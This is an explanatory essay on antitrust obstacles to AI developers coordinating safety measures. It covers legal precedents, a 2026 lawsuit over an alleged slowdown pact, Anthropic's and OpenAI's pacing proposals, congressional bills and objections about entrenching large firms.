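Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company could still face years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general.

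EU law is somewhat more open to such promises. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2008, however, the Court of Justice held that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by agreeing to pay some of them to close, even though the industry had too much capacity, but the processors could still seek an exemption. A promise not to sell an AI model without a particular safeguard resembles the washing-machine agreement, since customers can still buy the safer version, while a general pause is closer to the beef case.

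On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. Public agreement that slowing down would be wise is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows why lawyers might object even to an executive's essay. In late October, the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could take its part of the case to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

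### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

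Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is convincing for sharing jailbreaks but less so for joint delays because, as Mondaq notes, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

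Developers have little official guidance. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the previous administration. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. A developer can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable answer doesn't stop consumers or states from suing.

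The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill published by Senator Schiff's office, contains an antitrust exemption that Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes as a narrow one for sharing threat information. The bill's definitions include distillation and theft of model weights. The exemption could help developers catch an attacker who spreads requests across several companies, but it wouldn't protect a joint promise to withhold a model. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing statute on joint research, also gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

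Felstead would prefer Congress to require the pause. Developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a statute that required all of them to stop at a specified capability threshold. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026), but encouragement from legislators gives developers no defence under the Sherman Act.

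### Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

A developer can also make promises that depend on what its rivals do, without an agreement with them. Anthropic does this in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

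| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
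| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Outsiders will usually know even less. Whether Anthropic leads depends on models that its rivals haven't released, and on whether its own model is highly capable. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That figure alone doesn't show whether a model qualifies as highly capable, because Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

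The second commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, all with strong safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, the commitment applies only 41% of the time:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

One secretive company can therefore prevent it from applying, no matter how careful the others are. Neither of the first two commitments applies if Anthropic shares the lead with one careful rival and one careless one, which is fairly likely.

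A better safeguard is easier to observe. If a rival publishes a new kind of filter, outsiders can attack both companies' products and compare the results, though they would still have to guess what the filter would cost Anthropic. So the commitment that outsiders can check most easily is also the only one of the three that never requires a delay. It is also the only one that would cover the chemistry-capable model in the running example, unless that model could also automate AI research.

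Shared evaluators could make the other two more useful. METR has agreements to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm that each met a standard without passing one company's secrets to the other. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

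### OpenAI's and Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI published competing plans for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, but it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

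OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is:

perplexity = (p(1) × p(2) × … × p(N))^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction, but developers' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would fix this. But according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous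 without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, which is a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

Amodei wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve its successors, and a rule that capabilities can't advance faster than safeguards. Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as public release. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait.

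The difference could be large. Suppose each model takes 90 days to build its successor. With no waiting period, a developer gets through about four generations a year. A 14-day wait reduces that to 3.5, and a 90-day wait reduces it to two. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

### Bills that would let a regulator block a model

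Three proposals in Congress would go further than voluntary standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

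| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal | The three bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | Developers, through shared standards; government's role left open | Congress, with states free to go further | Congress and a federal regulator |
| Who verifies it | Not specified | Government-approved testers and embedded evaluators | Federal evaluations; the SAFE AI Act adds evaluators inside companies |
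| Foreign developers | Asks every frontier lab to commit | Export controls on China, alongside efforts at coordination | Likely to reach models sold in the US, but not work done abroad |
| Permission to use safeguards | None | Largely solves the antitrust problem if enacted | Largely solves the antitrust problem if enacted |

It matters whether a government can block a release and whether its rules for doing so are clear. In June, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law proposed mandatory government evaluations before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator couldn't block deployment, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed a deadline. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position can't know which safeguards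 would be enough.

A statute could require a safeguard and protect developers from a charge of conspiracy, yet leave other obstacles to using it. If Congress required tests for child abuse imagery without changing the criminal law, a developer might have to break one law to obey another. If it required developers to keep logs for 30 days, a bank would have fewer alternatives, but under the GDPR, the American requirement wouldn't count as a legal obligation that justifies keeping Europeans' data. A rule that bound only developers wouldn't stop the Pentagon from rejecting their restrictions. A law should therefore explicitly permit each safeguard it requires, with conditions, as the EU did for bias testing.

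### Would common rules entrench large firms?

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic adopts a constraint and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else.

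Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $100 billion. Open-weight developers have a bigger problem, because they can't keep logs on a model that runs on other people's machines, however much they spend.

Amodei replies in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. Its policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Legislators can do this by exempting companies below a certain size, as California does, although a small company can still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do fits the risk better, but a small company that crossed it would pay the full cost of compliance. Public funding for the tests would reduce that cost.

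The objection is strongest when the largest developers write and enforce the standard themselves, as the steel-conduit case suggests. It is weaker against a statute with independent testers, but legislators should still ask whether a cheaper safeguard would reduce the risk as much. A requirement can be necessary even if some companies would profit from it.

### Developers outside the agreement

Common rules prevent much less harm if an important developer doesn't adopt them, because dangerous users can move to that developer, as in the earlier example of four developers. They could move to a foreign developer, particularly one that publishes its model weights.

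Amodei's answer is to preserve America's lead. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop remote access from China to data centres, as InfoCom reports. If Chinese developers stay well behind, American ones can delay without being overtaken. But this doesn't remove the risk from models that Chinese developers can already build, and if the lead shrinks, American companies will have less time to delay.

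An agreement that covers only some countries, like restraint by a single developer, does more to prevent accidents than misuse, because criminals can choose the least protected model.

Some critics think Amodei's plan concedes too much to competition. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, argues for a ban instead of a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. But an American ban would have the same gap, since it wouldn't bind developers in other countries unless those countries adopted it too.

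Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreements with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes his warning that authoritarian governments might secretly break such agreements. Some safeguards are easier to verify than others. Anyone with access to a foreign chatbot can test what it refuses to do, but a laboratory could ignore a 90-day waiting period without releasing anything that outsiders could examine.
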